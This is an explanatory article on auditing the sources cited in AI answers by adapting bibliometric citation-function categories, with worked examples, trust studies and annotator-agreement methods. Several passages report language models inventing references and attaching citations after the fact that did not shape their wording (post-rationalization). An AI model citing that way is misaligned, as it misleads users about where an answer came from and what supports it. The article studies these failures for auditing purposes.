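# Using citation-function categories from bibliometrics to audit the sources an AI answer cites

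## What a citation does in a research paper and in an AI answer

A citation is a pointer from a passage of text to another document. In scholarly writing, it credits earlier work and shows where a claim, method or number came from. Bibliometrics, the quantitative study of scholarly literature, relies heavily on counting citations. Since the 1960s and 1970s, some bibliometricians have also sorted them by citation function, the role a citation plays in the surrounding text, separating references a paper builds on from those it mentions only in passing.

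Language models now write cited text too. A chatbot or search engine answers a question in prose, with links or small numerals that each lead to a web page. The bibliometric categories, which people have debated for decades, are a reasonable starting point for checking whether these sources support the answer. However, their makers had human authors in mind, and the process that places a source beside a sentence in an AI answer can be very different from the one that places it in a paper.

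### What readers expect of a citation

Readers of a research paper trust that each cited work exists, that it contains what the sentence attributes to it, and that the author consulted it and would have written something different, or at least less, without it. Human authors break all of these expectations at times, for example by copying references from other people's lists or citing a paper after reading only its abstract. Few readers find out, because few check. The interviews in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) indicate that checking citations gets little procedural attention even in peer review, and several participants had begun to worry about it only when AI-generated references became common. The practice stays roughly honest because a named author signs the paper, and anyone can ask that author why a reference is there.

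Readers seem to carry much of this over to chatbots. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American users in March 2025. One liked sources because they were proof of what the answer mentioned. Another felt that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". The first remark is about what the source contains, and the second is about how the answer was produced. A page can be excellent proof of a sentence that nobody did any research to write. Some participants were satisfied with one credible source, while others wanted ten. With only eight participants, aged 16 to 29, the study shows that these expectations exist but not how common they are.

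### How a citation gets into an AI answer

The simplest way for a language model to produce a citation is to recall it. A model with no access to documents has only what training left in its parameters. When asked for references, it generates them the way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the cited document exists. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links and invented titles and authors.

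Many AI systems now search for documents before answering. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds documents relevant to the question and adds their text to the model's input. According to Google's documentation, for example, a Gemini model assesses whether a search would improve the answer, generates one or more queries, processes the results and returns a reply with annotations. Each annotation links a segment of the reply, located by its start and end positions, to one or more web pages. OpenAI's *Deep research* documentation describes a similar format, in which each annotation gives a web address, a title and two positions in the text. These annotations show which page is linked to which words, but not what the page contributed to them.

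Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, note that a standard RAG system needs some further mechanism to refer the reader to the documents it retrieved. One option is for the model to write the citations along with the prose, choosing each source based on the retrieved pages and the text so far. Another is for the system to find a source for each claim after the draft is finished. Wallat and colleagues describe a hybrid in which the model reads retrieved documents and writes an answer without citations, and a separate search then supplies the links. This could easily mislead a reader, because the system did search before it wrote, but the pages it cites need not be the ones the model was given.

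*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods that cite while writing with four that attach citations to existing text. Two expert annotators judged whether the cited evidence backed every claim in an answer. Averaged over methods and datasets, it did in 78% of cases for the methods that attached citations afterwards and in 69% for those that cited while writing. Invented citations, or citations to sources outside the reference collection, appeared in 37% and 41% of cases respectively. Nearly all the methods ran on a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The ranking is more interesting, because the methods that gave better proof added their sources after the text was written. Anyone who scored these systems on proof alone would prefer those methods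 without noticing that their citations are no sign of research.

Deep research agents put more steps between reading a source and citing it. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model that can search the web, fetch a page, or stop. It searches and fetches until it has a pool of evidence, then uses that evidence to write a long, structured report. (A deep search agent has the same tools but looks for a specific fact.) In *Introducing deep research* (2025), the announcement of its own such product, OpenAI promised a report that draws on hundreds of online sources and takes tens of minutes. The agent can still lack evidence for a required section, and Yu and colleagues list among the typical failures the model filling such a section from its training.

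Some of these systems use several agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* describes one in which a lead agent plans the work, subagents search and return their findings, and the lead agent synthesizes them. A separate citation agent then goes through the documents and the report and decides where citations belong. The documents may well have shaped the report through the subagents' findings, but the citation agent did none of the research, so the position of a citation is weak evidence about which page shaped which sentence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tests two repairs to another multi-agent system, AI-Q, each aimed at a point where the text can stop matching its sources. One forbids the coordinating agent to use information that has no citation behind it, and the other gives that agent raw snippets from the cited pages instead of the researcher agents'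 summaries.

### Three questions about one citation

In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Germany. The model answers Berlin and cites two documents. One states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and the other states that Berlin has the best nightlife.

Both citation markers come directly after a single statement, meaning the smallest piece of an answer that carries a citation and that one can check as true or false. Nothing in the wording distinguishes the two citations. A person labelling citation functions would probably call both evidence, and could do so without opening either document.

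The labeller has to read the documents to decide whether a source supports the statement. The capital page shows that the statement is true. A shallow match can also accept the night-life page because it contains the word "Berlin", even though that page doesn't support the statement.

An AI answer and the documents it cites cannot show whether the model used a source, in the sense that the source affected what the model wrote. A language model hardly needs a document to complete a sentence about the German capital. It may have taken "Berlin" from a page about the capital, or it may have produced the word from training and then cited a page that contained it. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization and stress that the output is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires examining or interfering with the process that produced the answer. Wallat and colleagues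 also describe citations to documents that the model did draw on but that do not contain the statement, so a lack of support does not rule out use.

So the capital page can be evidence by role, fully support its statement, and have had no effect on the answer. Suppose the model adds a second sentence saying the city is known for its night-life, and moves the night-life citation there. That citation's role changes to background, and the night-life page now more or less supports its statement. The page has also probably affected the text, since a model asked only for a capital would seldom mention night-life unprompted. A reader who wanted to know the capital still wouldn't need the sentence or its source.

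### Why decorative sources matter

A source is decorative if removing it would lose nothing, and load-bearing otherwise. Both labels need a qualifier, because a source can matter to an answer's evidence or to its wording. In the original Berlin answer, the night-life page is decorative for the evidence. If the model produced "Berlin" from training, the capital page is decorative for the wording, even though it supplies all the evidence. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the statement is true, but a reader who took the link as a sign of research has drawn a false conclusion about where the answer came from.

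Decorative sources can also hide the lack of a source for the main claim. In another of Wallat and colleagues' examples, a user asks how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cites two documents for the word "novel" and three for the title, which the user had already supplied, but none for the length of the coma, three months. A count of citations makes this answer look well sourced. Average citation accuracy could make it look even better, because a title is easy to cite correctly.

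Reference counts can also be a poor guide because they may reflect a chatbot's settings rather than what a question needs. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) put 30 questions on sport, politics, geography, science and literature to nine chatbots in July 2025, repeating each question in fresh sessions. Claude returned exactly ten references every time, which they attribute to a probable hard-coded setting, while DeepSeek averaged 2.1. Questions on such varied subjects are unlikely to have all needed ten sources.

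None of this would do much harm if readers opened the links. In a follow-up with 12 students, Ouyang and Narechania found that the rates of hovering over and clicking on references stayed below 25% for every chatbot, while satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 on a 5-point scale. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot and similarly found that they trusted answers more because of the citations and felt no need to check.

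### An experiment with random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of how readers respond to citations that have nothing to do with the answer. On 13 March 2024 they recruited 303 people through Prolific, an online panel, and asked each to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot. ChatGPT4 wrote the answers, which the site cut to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as small numerals that revealed a web address when the mouse passed over them. Of the participants who saw citations, 110 were shown valid addresses and 87 were shown random ones, drawn from the citations for earlier participants' questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

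Even the valid citations were added after the answer was written. The site found them by sending the finished answer to Google and taking the top results, so no source in the experiment affected the model's wording. In the terms above, every citation was decorative for the wording, and the random ones were almost always decorative for the evidence too.

Mean trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was statistically significant, but the increase from one to five was not. In a regression that controlled for demographics, Ding and colleagues found that a citation raised trust by 0.394 points and that a random citation raised it by 0.268 points less. They conclude that even random citations raise trust.

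The finding that citations raise trust is better supported than the finding that random citations do. The two coefficients put random citations about 0.13 points ahead of no citations, which is roughly a third of the advantage of valid citations and not much larger than the coefficients' standard errors (0.091 and 0.087). The regression also treats some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about ten of them, so the reported standard errors are probably too small.

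Participants rarely checked citations, which helps explain how a random link could pass as a real source. They checked citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, just under 10%, and moving the mouse over the numeral counted as checking. When they checked a random citation, mean trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. This is consistent with checking having removed the trust advantage, but does not prove it, because people who checked may already have been doubtful.

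Later, larger experiments have had mixed results. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, a preregistered experiment with 4,927 American adults, Li and Aral (2025) found that reference links raised trust in AI search results equally whether the links were valid, broken or invented. This is stronger evidence than Ding and colleagues' that worthless citations raise trust, though the rise was significant for only three of the nine topics. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that naming sources raised trust for factual and technical questions, but users largely ignored it for subjective ones. Warren and colleagues, with 5,151 participants, found that source labels had only small effects, which disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. However, their participants judged a screenshot and had no link to follow. Outside an experiment, nobody tells users afterwards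 whether the answer was right, so they often keep their first impression.

Citations, then, have a modest and uneven effect on trust, but the effect depends little on whether the source is any good, and readers cannot be relied on to check. Someone else has to, and the bibliometric categories are tempting for this because they can be assigned from the text alone. With human authors this often works well enough. A person who writes that they adapted a colleague's method has normally adapted it, so the label also reveals something about how the paper was produced. A language model has learned from a vast number of such sentences and can produce another whether or not it drew on a source. Can categories made for human authors still detect sources that neither support an AI answer's claims nor influenced its wording?

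## Choosing categories from the bibliometric schemes

An auditor sorting the citations in an AI answer can borrow from dozens of existing schemes. Many go back to Eugene Garfield, the creator of the Science Citation Index, who in 1965 listed fifteen reasons for citing earlier work. Some citations support the new text by substantiating a claim, authenticating a physical constant or other data, identifying a method, offering background reading, or pointing to the publication where an idea, or a term named after a person, first appeared. Others express disagreement, as when authors correct their own work or someone else's, criticize it, disown an idea, or dispute a claim to priority. Authors also cite work to pay homage to pioneers, credit peers, and alert readers to work that is forthcoming or hard to find.

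The reasons for citing on Garfield's list overlap, and he gave no test for telling them apart. A reference to the inventor of a technique can identify the method, credit a peer and pay homage at once, but the reader sees only a name and a year. Anyone labelling another person's references therefore needs questions they can answer from the text alone.

### Five questions about a reference

In *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations*, Moravcsik and Murugesan (1975) asked five questions about each reference in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics, published in *Physical Review* between 1968 and 1972.

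| Categories | Question | Share of references |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual or operational | Does the paper take a concept or theory from the reference, or a tool or technique? | 53% conceptual, 43% operational |
| Organic or perfunctory | Is the reference necessary for understanding the paper or working out its content, or does it mainly acknowledge other work in the area? | 60% organic, 41% perfunctory |
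| Evolutionary or juxtapositional | Does the paper build on the reference, or offer an alternative to it? | 59% evolutionary, 40% juxtapositional |
| Confirmative or negational | Does the paper treat the reference as correct, or dispute it? | 87% confirmative, 14% negational |
| Redundant or not | Is the reference one of several that all make the same point? | 31% redundant |

The shares in a pair need not add up to 100%, because a reference could belong on both sides or on neither. Reviewers give different sample sizes, probably because they count different units. Bornmann and Daniel (2008), in *What do citation counts measure?*, give 575 citations, and Nicolaisen, in *Citation Analysis*, gives 706 references.

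The five answers are largely independent of one another. Suppose a user asks how high Mont Blanc is. The model replies that it is about 4,806 metres high and cites three pages that give this height. It converts the height into feet with a factor from a fourth page, and mentions that climbers first reached the summit in 1786, citing a fifth. It also cites an old guidebook, noting that the guidebook's figure of 4,810 metres is out of date. The conversion page is operational. The page on the first ascent is perfunctory, since nobody needs it to understand the reply, and the guidebook is negational. The three pages on the height are redundant, but they are also organic, because the height is what the user asked for.

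References are redundant only as a group. An auditor could delete any two of the three pages on the height without loss, but not all three. The physicists could therefore have dropped fewer than the 31% of references counted as redundant: about 16% if the redundant references came in pairs, and about 21% if they came in threes.

The test for an organic reference covers both whether a reader needs it to understand the paper and whether the author needed it to work out what the paper contains. These needs usually go together for a human author but may not for a model, as in the Berlin example, so an auditor has to ask about each separately.

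### Why the perfunctory share varies so much

Other researchers who measured something similar found figures much lower than 41%. Nicolaisen compares it with 20% in a study by Chubin and Moitra (1975) and 26% in one by Cano (1989).

Chubin and Moitra classified the references in 43 physics articles from 1968 and 1969. They divided affirmative references into four kinds. A basic reference is one the paper's findings depend on. A subsidiary reference supplies a method or mathematical result that the paper needs. An additional reference contains an independent observation that the author agrees with, and a perfunctory reference is mentioned without further comment. Negational references, which reject the earlier work in part or in whole, made up 5%, compared with 14% in Moravcsik and Murugesan's sample.

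Both samples came from physics and from nearly the same years, so the gap between 41% and 20% is probably due more to the categories than to authors' citing habits. Moravcsik and Murugesan asked whether readers needed the cited paper to follow the argument, whereas Chubin and Moitra asked whether the author commented on it. If a cited paper agrees with the author's result and the author says so in a sentence, Chubin and Moitra would class the citation as "additional". Moravcsik and Murugesan would have had to call the same citation perfunctory if readers didn't need it.

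An AI answer would do very badly on the test for comment. Schreieder and colleagues found that in-line markers are the default citation style in AI-generated text; sentences that name their source are a separate style. A numeral at the end of a sentence doesn't comment on the source, so a labeller who applied the test literally would have to call nearly every citation in such an answer perfunctory, including the only evidence for its main claim.

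Cano's 26% comes from Moravcsik and Murugesan's scheme, but engineers labelled the references in their own articles. Authors know of influences that a reader cannot see, which would be a good reason for a lower figure. They may also dislike admitting that a reference was unnecessary. Nicolaisen adds that people are often partly unaware of why they chose one source over another, so their answers are not conclusive.

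The results also depend on the material being classified. In *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties*, Murugesan and Moravcsik (1978) extended their method to more of physics. They found a significantly higher share of organic citations in high-energy physics than in nuclear or solid-state physics, and a much higher share in American journals than in Soviet ones.

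Some schemes don't directly show what share of citations is perfunctory. Spiegel-Rösing (1977) sorted 2,309 citations in the journal *Science Studies* into thirteen categories, but about 80% fell into one, for sources that substantiate a statement or point to further information. An auditor of AI answers needs to separate proof from further reading, though a historian may not. Hanney and colleagues (2005), who wanted to trace the effects of health research, rated each citation's importance as peripheral, limited, considerable or essential, instead of asking only whether it was important. Anyone using their scale to count unimportant citations has to decide whether to include the "limited" ones.

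Bornmann and Daniel reviewed about 30 studies of citing behaviour and called the results scarcely reliable, because the studies vary widely in design and are hard to replicate. An auditor therefore has no normal share of perfunctory citations to compare an AI answer against. A finding that 40% of a chatbot's citations are perfunctory means little without the definition of "perfunctory" and the name of whoever applied it. Comparing two chatbots using the same coding sheet is more reliable.

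### Schemes for automatic labelling

Computational linguists later changed the categories because they wanted software to do the labelling. *Automatic classification of citation function* (Teufel, Siddharthan and Tidhar, 2006) defines citation function as the author's reason for citing a paper. Its twelve categories fall into four broad groups: weaknesses in the cited work, contrasts and comparisons, positive relations such as use or agreement, and everything else, which counts as neutral. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2019) reports that the sample was 2,829 citations in 116 papers. About 63% of the citations were neutral.

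The word "reason" in that definition is too strong for the method, because Teufel and colleagues' labels come from the citing text. "Reason" is reasonable shorthand when the author is human, but "role" is safer for a language model, because a citation has a role in the text whatever produced it.

Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, gave each citation two labels. The first describes its function: background, motivation, use, extension, continuation of the authors' own work, comparison or contrast, or future work. The second describes its centrality, which is whether the citation is essential to understanding the paper's contribution or only positions the paper among others. They applied both labels to 1,969 citations from natural language processing (NLP) papers.

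The two labels often agree. The essential label applied to 98% of use citations, 95% of extensions, 90% of continuations, 23% of comparisons and no background citations. Weighting these figures by how common each function was puts about 26% of all citations in the essential group and 74% in the positioning group. The positioning share is far higher than the 41% labelled perfunctory, but it includes most comparisons with rival methods, which a reader may well need. Jurgens and colleagues deliberately added extra citations from rare functions to the sample, so the shares do not describe the field exactly.

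By 2018 the same group had reduced the functions to six. Cohan, Ammar and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications*, report that citations in the group's dataset are 51% background, 19% use and 18% comparison or contrast, with 4% or 5% each for motivation, extension and future work. They considered most earlier schemes too fine-grained because some categories were too rare to be informative. Their dataset, SciCite, sorts 11,020 citations from computer science and medicine into three categories: background (58%), method (29%) and comparison of results (13%).

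SciCite is sensible for navigating scientific literature but poorly suited to auditing AI answers. Cohan and colleagues give "Recent evidence suggests that co-occurring alexithymia may explain deficits", followed by a numbered citation, as an example of the background category. (Alexithymia is difficulty in recognizing one's own emotions.) An auditor would want to call this evidence, because the citation is meant to support the sentence's claim. Most sentences in an AI answer look like this, so SciCite would put nearly all of them in the background category, much as Spiegel-Rösing's largest category took in 80% of the citations she classified.

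The commercial citation index scite uses another three categories: supporting, contrasting and mentioning. In scite, a supporting citation is one where a later paper backs up the findings of an earlier one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, adapted the categories but reversed the direction of support, so that a supporting citation is one where the cited work provides evidence, methods or findings in line with the citing paper. In 1,746 papers from three 2025 NLP conferences, they found that 21% of citations were supporting, 19% contrasting and 60% mentioning.

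Neither meaning is support in the auditor's sense, which requires the source to show that the statement is true. Liu and colleagues removed citing sentences from the papers and had six language models write replacements, with references. Another model then labelled every sentence without seeing the cited works or even their titles. A bibliographic database contained 87% of the human authors' references but only 40% to 82% of each model's, partly because the models invented some. The labelling model could therefore label a sentence "supporting" even if the paper it cited did not exist. The replacements were also less critical than the originals. Only 11% to 17% of their citations were contrasting, so an auditor should expect criticism to be rare in AI answers.

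A separate line of research classifies citations only as important or incidental, rather than by function. One early version scores citations from 0 to 3, with mentions as related work (0) and comparisons (1) counted as incidental, and using the cited work (2) or extending it (3) counted as important. Pride and Knoth (2017), in *Incidental or influential?*, reviewed a decade of such work. In a passage that Lemire (2017) quotes, they note that human labellers in different studies found 10.3%, 14.3% and 17.9% of citations influential.

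These shares vary less than the perfunctory shares do, perhaps because the question is simpler. But "important" here means important to the citing research. An AI answer seldom extends a method or reuses a dataset, so by this standard almost all its citations would be incidental. That would include the page showing Mont Blanc's height, even though it is important to the user who asked about the mountain.

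The existing scheme closest to what an auditor needs is in *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026), software for checking manuscripts. It starts from the rule that a citation is justified if and only if removing it would weaken the argument. The software assigns each citation one of eight functions, each with a weight for how much a failed check should matter: evidence 1.0, contrast 0.9, method 0.8, definition 0.7, example 0.6, attribution of an idea 0.5, tool or dataset 0.4, and context 0.2.

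This scheme, unlike the earlier ones, gives evidence its own category, but its weights create a new risk. If the software mislabels an evidence citation as context, a source that fails to support its statement counts only a fifth as much as it should, and the labelling error hides the more serious error in the answer. A safer procedure is to record the citation's role and the result of the check separately, and to apply any weights only once both are known.

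### Why authors cite, and what remains for a language model

All these schemes rest on assumptions about why people cite, and sociologists have never agreed on that. Robert Merton, who founded the sociology of science, treated a citation as acknowledgment of an intellectual debt. Scientists give their findings away by publishing them, and colleagues who build on the findings give them recognition in return. Merton wrote in 1988 that a citation provides "a pellet of peer recognition" (quoted in *Citations versus expert opinions*, 2020). On this view, references are a fair record of influence because authors cite the work that influenced them. Nicolaisen notes that, ideally, authors would cite every publication to which they owe a debt.

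A citation in an AI answer doesn't show that the model used the source, so an auditor can't make the inference that Merton's theory would allow. A language model has no career that recognition could advance, and it doesn't feel obliged to anyone. It does depend on other people's work, through training and any documents it retrieves, and one could call that a debt, but nothing links the debt to what the model cites. A model that wrote "Berlin" from training owes the word to a vast number of pages, and no answer could list them.

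*Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three functions of citation in scholarship: verification, credit and provenance, which means tracing where information came from. Verification and provenance carry over to AI answers better than credit does. Verification depends on whether the source supports the claim, and provenance depends on whether the AI used the source. The paper also notes that work on citation by language models has concentrated almost entirely on verification.

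In 1977, Nigel Gilbert proposed a less flattering theory, that references are tools of persuasion. On this view, authors cite reputable people because doing so makes their claims harder to reject. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) explains that, under this theory, it doesn't matter whether the cited work influenced the author. References can be selected for their persuasiveness even if nobody intends to mislead. If a developer trains a model on people's ratings, and the raters prefer answers with impressive references, training will favour impressive references.

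Some of what Liu and colleagues found fits Gilbert's account. Besides citing papers less often to contrast with them, the models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those human authors chose for the same type of citation. But this may also be because famous papers appear more often in the training text, which makes models more likely to cite them. Under either explanation, a citation to a respectable source is weak evidence that the model used it.

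Henry Small suggested in 1978 that a much-cited document becomes a symbol for a concept. For example, Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* often stands for the idea that science changes through paradigm shifts. *Citation concept analysis (CCA)* (2019) notes that Small's idea is compatible with both older theories, since an author can use a symbol to give credit or to persuade.

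Small's theory requires the least of the writer, and it best describes the references a language model recalls from memory. If "paradigm shift" appeared next to Kuhn's name thousands of times in a model's training data, the model can reproduce the pair without having the book among its documents. People also cite books they haven't read in much this way. Kuhn may be the right name for the idea even when the specific statement before the citation appears nowhere in the book. An auditor should therefore be especially careful with famous sources, because they can look right whether or not they support the statement.

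Nicolaisen offers a fourth theory. As Tahamtan and Bornmann summarize it, authors avoid careless and dishonest referencing because they fear criticism from their peers. A model has no reputation to lose, although its developer does, so the pressure to cite carefully and honestly must come from people who check its answers.

Even for human authors, a citation's role can differ from the reason for it. In 1990, Leydesdorff and Amsterdamska reported on a questionnaire sent to 239 authors who had cited one of four biochemistry papers. The 107 who replied gave reasons that did not correspond directly to what the citations did in their texts. Leydesdorff and Amsterdamska distinguish what a cited text gives the citing author, a "cognitive resource", from what it gives the citing text, an "evidential context". When a model replaces the author, the cognitive resource becomes use. The evidential context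 covers both role and support, which an auditor still has to separate.

### The questions rewritten for AI answers

The table below shows how each category applies to an AI answer and the minimum an auditor needs to decide whether it applies. "Answer text" includes the user's question. "Access to the model" means the auditor can rerun the model under changed conditions or examine how it produced the answer.

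| Category | Question for an AI answer | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual or operational | Does the answer present the source as the origin of a fact or idea, or of a method, tool or dataset? | Answer text |
| Organic or perfunctory, for the statement | Does the person who asked need this statement? | Answer text |
| Organic or perfunctory, for the evidence | Would the statement lack proof without this source? | This source and the others cited for the statement |
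| Organic or perfunctory, for the wording | Would the model have written something different without this source? | Access to the model |
| Evolutionary or juxtapositional | Did the model build on the source, or does the answer present it as an alternative? | Access to the model for building on it; answer text for an alternative |
| Confirmative or negational | Does the answer treat the source as right or wrong? | Answer text |
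| Redundant | Do several cited sources make the same point? | All sources cited for that point |
| Evidence | Does the answer use the citation to back a claim, and does the source in fact show the claim to be true? | Answer text for the role; source for the support |
| Use of a method | Does the answer credit the source with a method, and did the model follow it? | Answer text for the credit; source and access to the model for the rest |
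| Background or context | Does the statement only add context? | Answer text |
| Extension | Does the answer go beyond what the source contains? | Source |
| Motivation or future work | Does the answer cite the source to show why the question matters, or as something to read next? | Answer text |
| Supporting, contrasting or mentioning | Does the answer present the source as agreeing or disagreeing with its claims? | Answer text |
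| Important or incidental | Would the answer lose evidence, or change its wording, without the source? | Sources for the evidence; access to the model for the wording |
| Credit for an idea | Did the idea first appear in this source? | Source and earlier literature |

Homage has no row because it is purely a motive for citing. The organic or perfunctory pair is split into three rows because an answer can need a source for the statement, the evidence or the wording without needing it for the other two.

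A sheet for labelling functions should include only questions that a labeller can answer from the text of the AI answer alone. The five labels below are this reference's own proposal and are untested.

| Label | When to apply it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The statement answers the user's question or gives a reason for the answer. | The three pages for the height of Mont Blanc |
| Method | The answer credits the source with a procedure, definition, dataset or calculation that it relies on. | The page with the factor for converting metres to feet |
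| Background | The statement adds context that the user could do without. | The page on the first ascent |
| Criticism | The answer presents the source as wrong, out of date or in conflict with another source. | The old guidebook |
| No role | The citation follows words that make no claim, or only repeat what the user supplied. | A citation directly after the name "Mont Blanc" |

The last label is rarely needed in scholarship. Fewer than 1% of SciCite's annotations were labeled "other", often because the extracted passage was incomplete or too short. AI answers probably need the label more often. For example, it would apply at least three times in the answer about Gabby's coma, which gave three citations for a title that the user had typed.

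The auditor labels each pairing of a citation with a statement, so a page cited twice can have two roles. The auditor also considers the sentences before and after the citation. In an example from Jurgens and colleagues, a citation looks like background on its own, but the previous sentence shows that the authors built their dataset from the cited work. If two labels fit, criticism and method take precedence, because the wording usually makes them explicit. If the auditor still can't decide between evidence and background, the label should be evidence, so that the source gets the stricter check.

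Support, redundancy and use each get their own column, which the auditor leaves empty until they have opened the sources or tested the model. The auditor should assign the function label before these checks, because someone who already knows that a page fails to support its statement may be tempted to label the citation "background", which would make the failure look harmless.

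## Assigning the categories to human and machine text

The five-label sheet is useful only if two people working separately mostly choose the same labels. People who label citations in research papers still disagree often, despite decades of practice in the field. Language models can label citations faster, but they have difficulty with some of the same distinctions.

### What the labeller sees

A labeller can read the citing sentence alone, some of the text around it, or the whole document. In *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) gave a language model only the citing sentence and the category definitions, with a tag marking the citation to label. The tag would be equally useful for AI answers, where one sentence may end with three citation numbers. Without it, two labellers can disagree just because they labelled different citations.

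The citing sentence alone is often not enough to categorize a citation. Liu and colleagues give an example from a paper on compressing text for language models, in which a contrasting citation looks like praise when its sentence is read alone. That sentence cites three papers and says that some methods select relevant passages and are more efficient. The next sentence begins with "However" and explains what such methods miss.

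Other researchers give the labeller the whole paper. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) studies how scientists adopt AI models. After mixed success with existing classifiers, it used GPT-4 models to read each paper in full and label citations as background, use or extension. Byers, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot data citation function classification using transformer-based large language models (LLMs)*, did the same for citations of genetic datasets, because the clues to how authors used a dataset are often scattered over several sections.

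An AI answer is usually short enough to show the labeller in full, along with the user's question, which the labeller needs to tell evidence from background. Reports from deep research tools are longer, and those in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) run from 1,500 to 4,000 words. For most citations in these reports, the question, the section heading and the surrounding paragraph are probably enough.

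*ACT2*, a dataset for training classifiers, includes the abstracts of the cited papers because they could improve the classifiers' accuracy. Using the abstracts makes sense for predicting an author's purpose, but in an audit the labeller should assign the citation's function before seeing the source.

Researchers usually allow one label per citation, as *When Large Language Models Meet Citation* (2023) notes. Byers and colleagues allowed several and gave the model no fixed list of labels. In one case the model listed two uses of a genome, as the "root" and as the "outgroup" of an evolutionary tree, although the authors had used it in only one way. The team had to merge such duplicates before scoring the output. One label for each pairing of citation and statement is easier to count, and a labeller who is torn between two can write the second choice in a notes column.

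### Settling disagreements

Two people should label the same citations independently before comparing answers. Nishikawa and Koshiba (2024), in *Exploring the applicability of Large Language Models to citation context analysis*, describe a project in which a researcher and a graduate student did this using a written manual. When their labels differed, each explained their choice and could change it. For each set of categories, the project then kept the labels of whoever had changed fewer. This method is quick, but it favours the person less willing to reconsider their labels.

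Byers and colleagues had two experts meet and reach a consensus before they saw the model's output, so it could not sway them. Liu and colleagues took the majority vote of three people, which works unless all three choose different labels. For an audit, a reasonable compromise is to have a third person label only the disputed citations. The auditor should also keep the original labels, because agreement after a discussion doesn't show that the categories were clear to begin with.

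### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is misleading when one label is very common. Suppose two people label 100 citations in AI answers as either evidence or background. The first labels 80 of them evidence, the second labels 70 evidence, and they give the same label to 80 of the 100. If both had assigned labels at random at these rates, they would have agreed on evidence for 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of citations and on background for 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so chance alone would produce 62% agreement.

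Kappa measures how much of the remaining 38% the labellers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), people generally consider values above 0.6 acceptable and values above 0.8 strong. The two labellers in the example agree on four citations in five, but their kappa falls short of both thresholds.

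Rare labels can also make kappa low even when annotators agree on most items. For *BAIT* (2026), a study of wording in news articles that triggers cognitive biases, two people read 50 articles. One marked a particular trigger in three articles and the other in four. They agreed on 45 of the 50 (90%), but chance agreement was 87%, so kappa was only 0.23. These counts imply that they marked only one article in common.

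"Criticism" and "no role" may well be this rare in AI answers. An auditor should therefore report agreement separately for each label, with the raw counts, and add more examples of the rare labels to the sample that two people label. A kappa from such a sample shows whether labellers can recognize the rare cases, though it doesn't describe their agreement on the ordinary mix of citations.

### How well people and software do

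In the project that Nishikawa and Koshiba describe, two trained labellers used a manual to sort citations by purpose into background, comparison, criticism, evidence and use. They agreed on 71.8% of the citations before any discussion, which gives a kappa of only 0.29. Chance agreement must have been about 60%, mainly because most of the citations were background. They did somewhat better on whether the author's attitude was positive, negative or neutral, with a kappa of 0.45.

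The three people who checked labels for Liu and colleagues also differed widely. They read the same sentences from research papers, but one called 23% of them supporting and another 42%. An auditor who relied on a single labeller could get either figure.

Researchers usually score software with F1, which combines precision and recall. For each category, precision is the share of citations the software put there that belong there, and recall is the share of citations belonging there that the software found. Macro F1 averages the scores for all categories, giving each equal weight. Equal weighting matters for ACL-ARC, the dataset with six functions that Jurgens and colleagues created, because about half its citations are background. A program that labeled every citation as background would be right 51% of the time, but its macro F1 would be about 11%.

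Early scores were low. *Overview of the 2021 SDP 3C Citation Context Classification Shared Task* (Kunnath, Pride and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best macro F1 among 22 competing teams was 0.27 for classifying a citation's purpose and 0.60 for classifying its influence.

Koloveas and colleagues tested twelve open language models with at most 27 billion parameters each. The best was the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Without further training, it scored an F1 of 80% on SciCite's three categories and 62% on ACL-ARC's six. Training it on labelled examples raised these scores to 87% and 68%. The ACL-ARC scores are probably lower because that dataset has more categories and some of them are rare.

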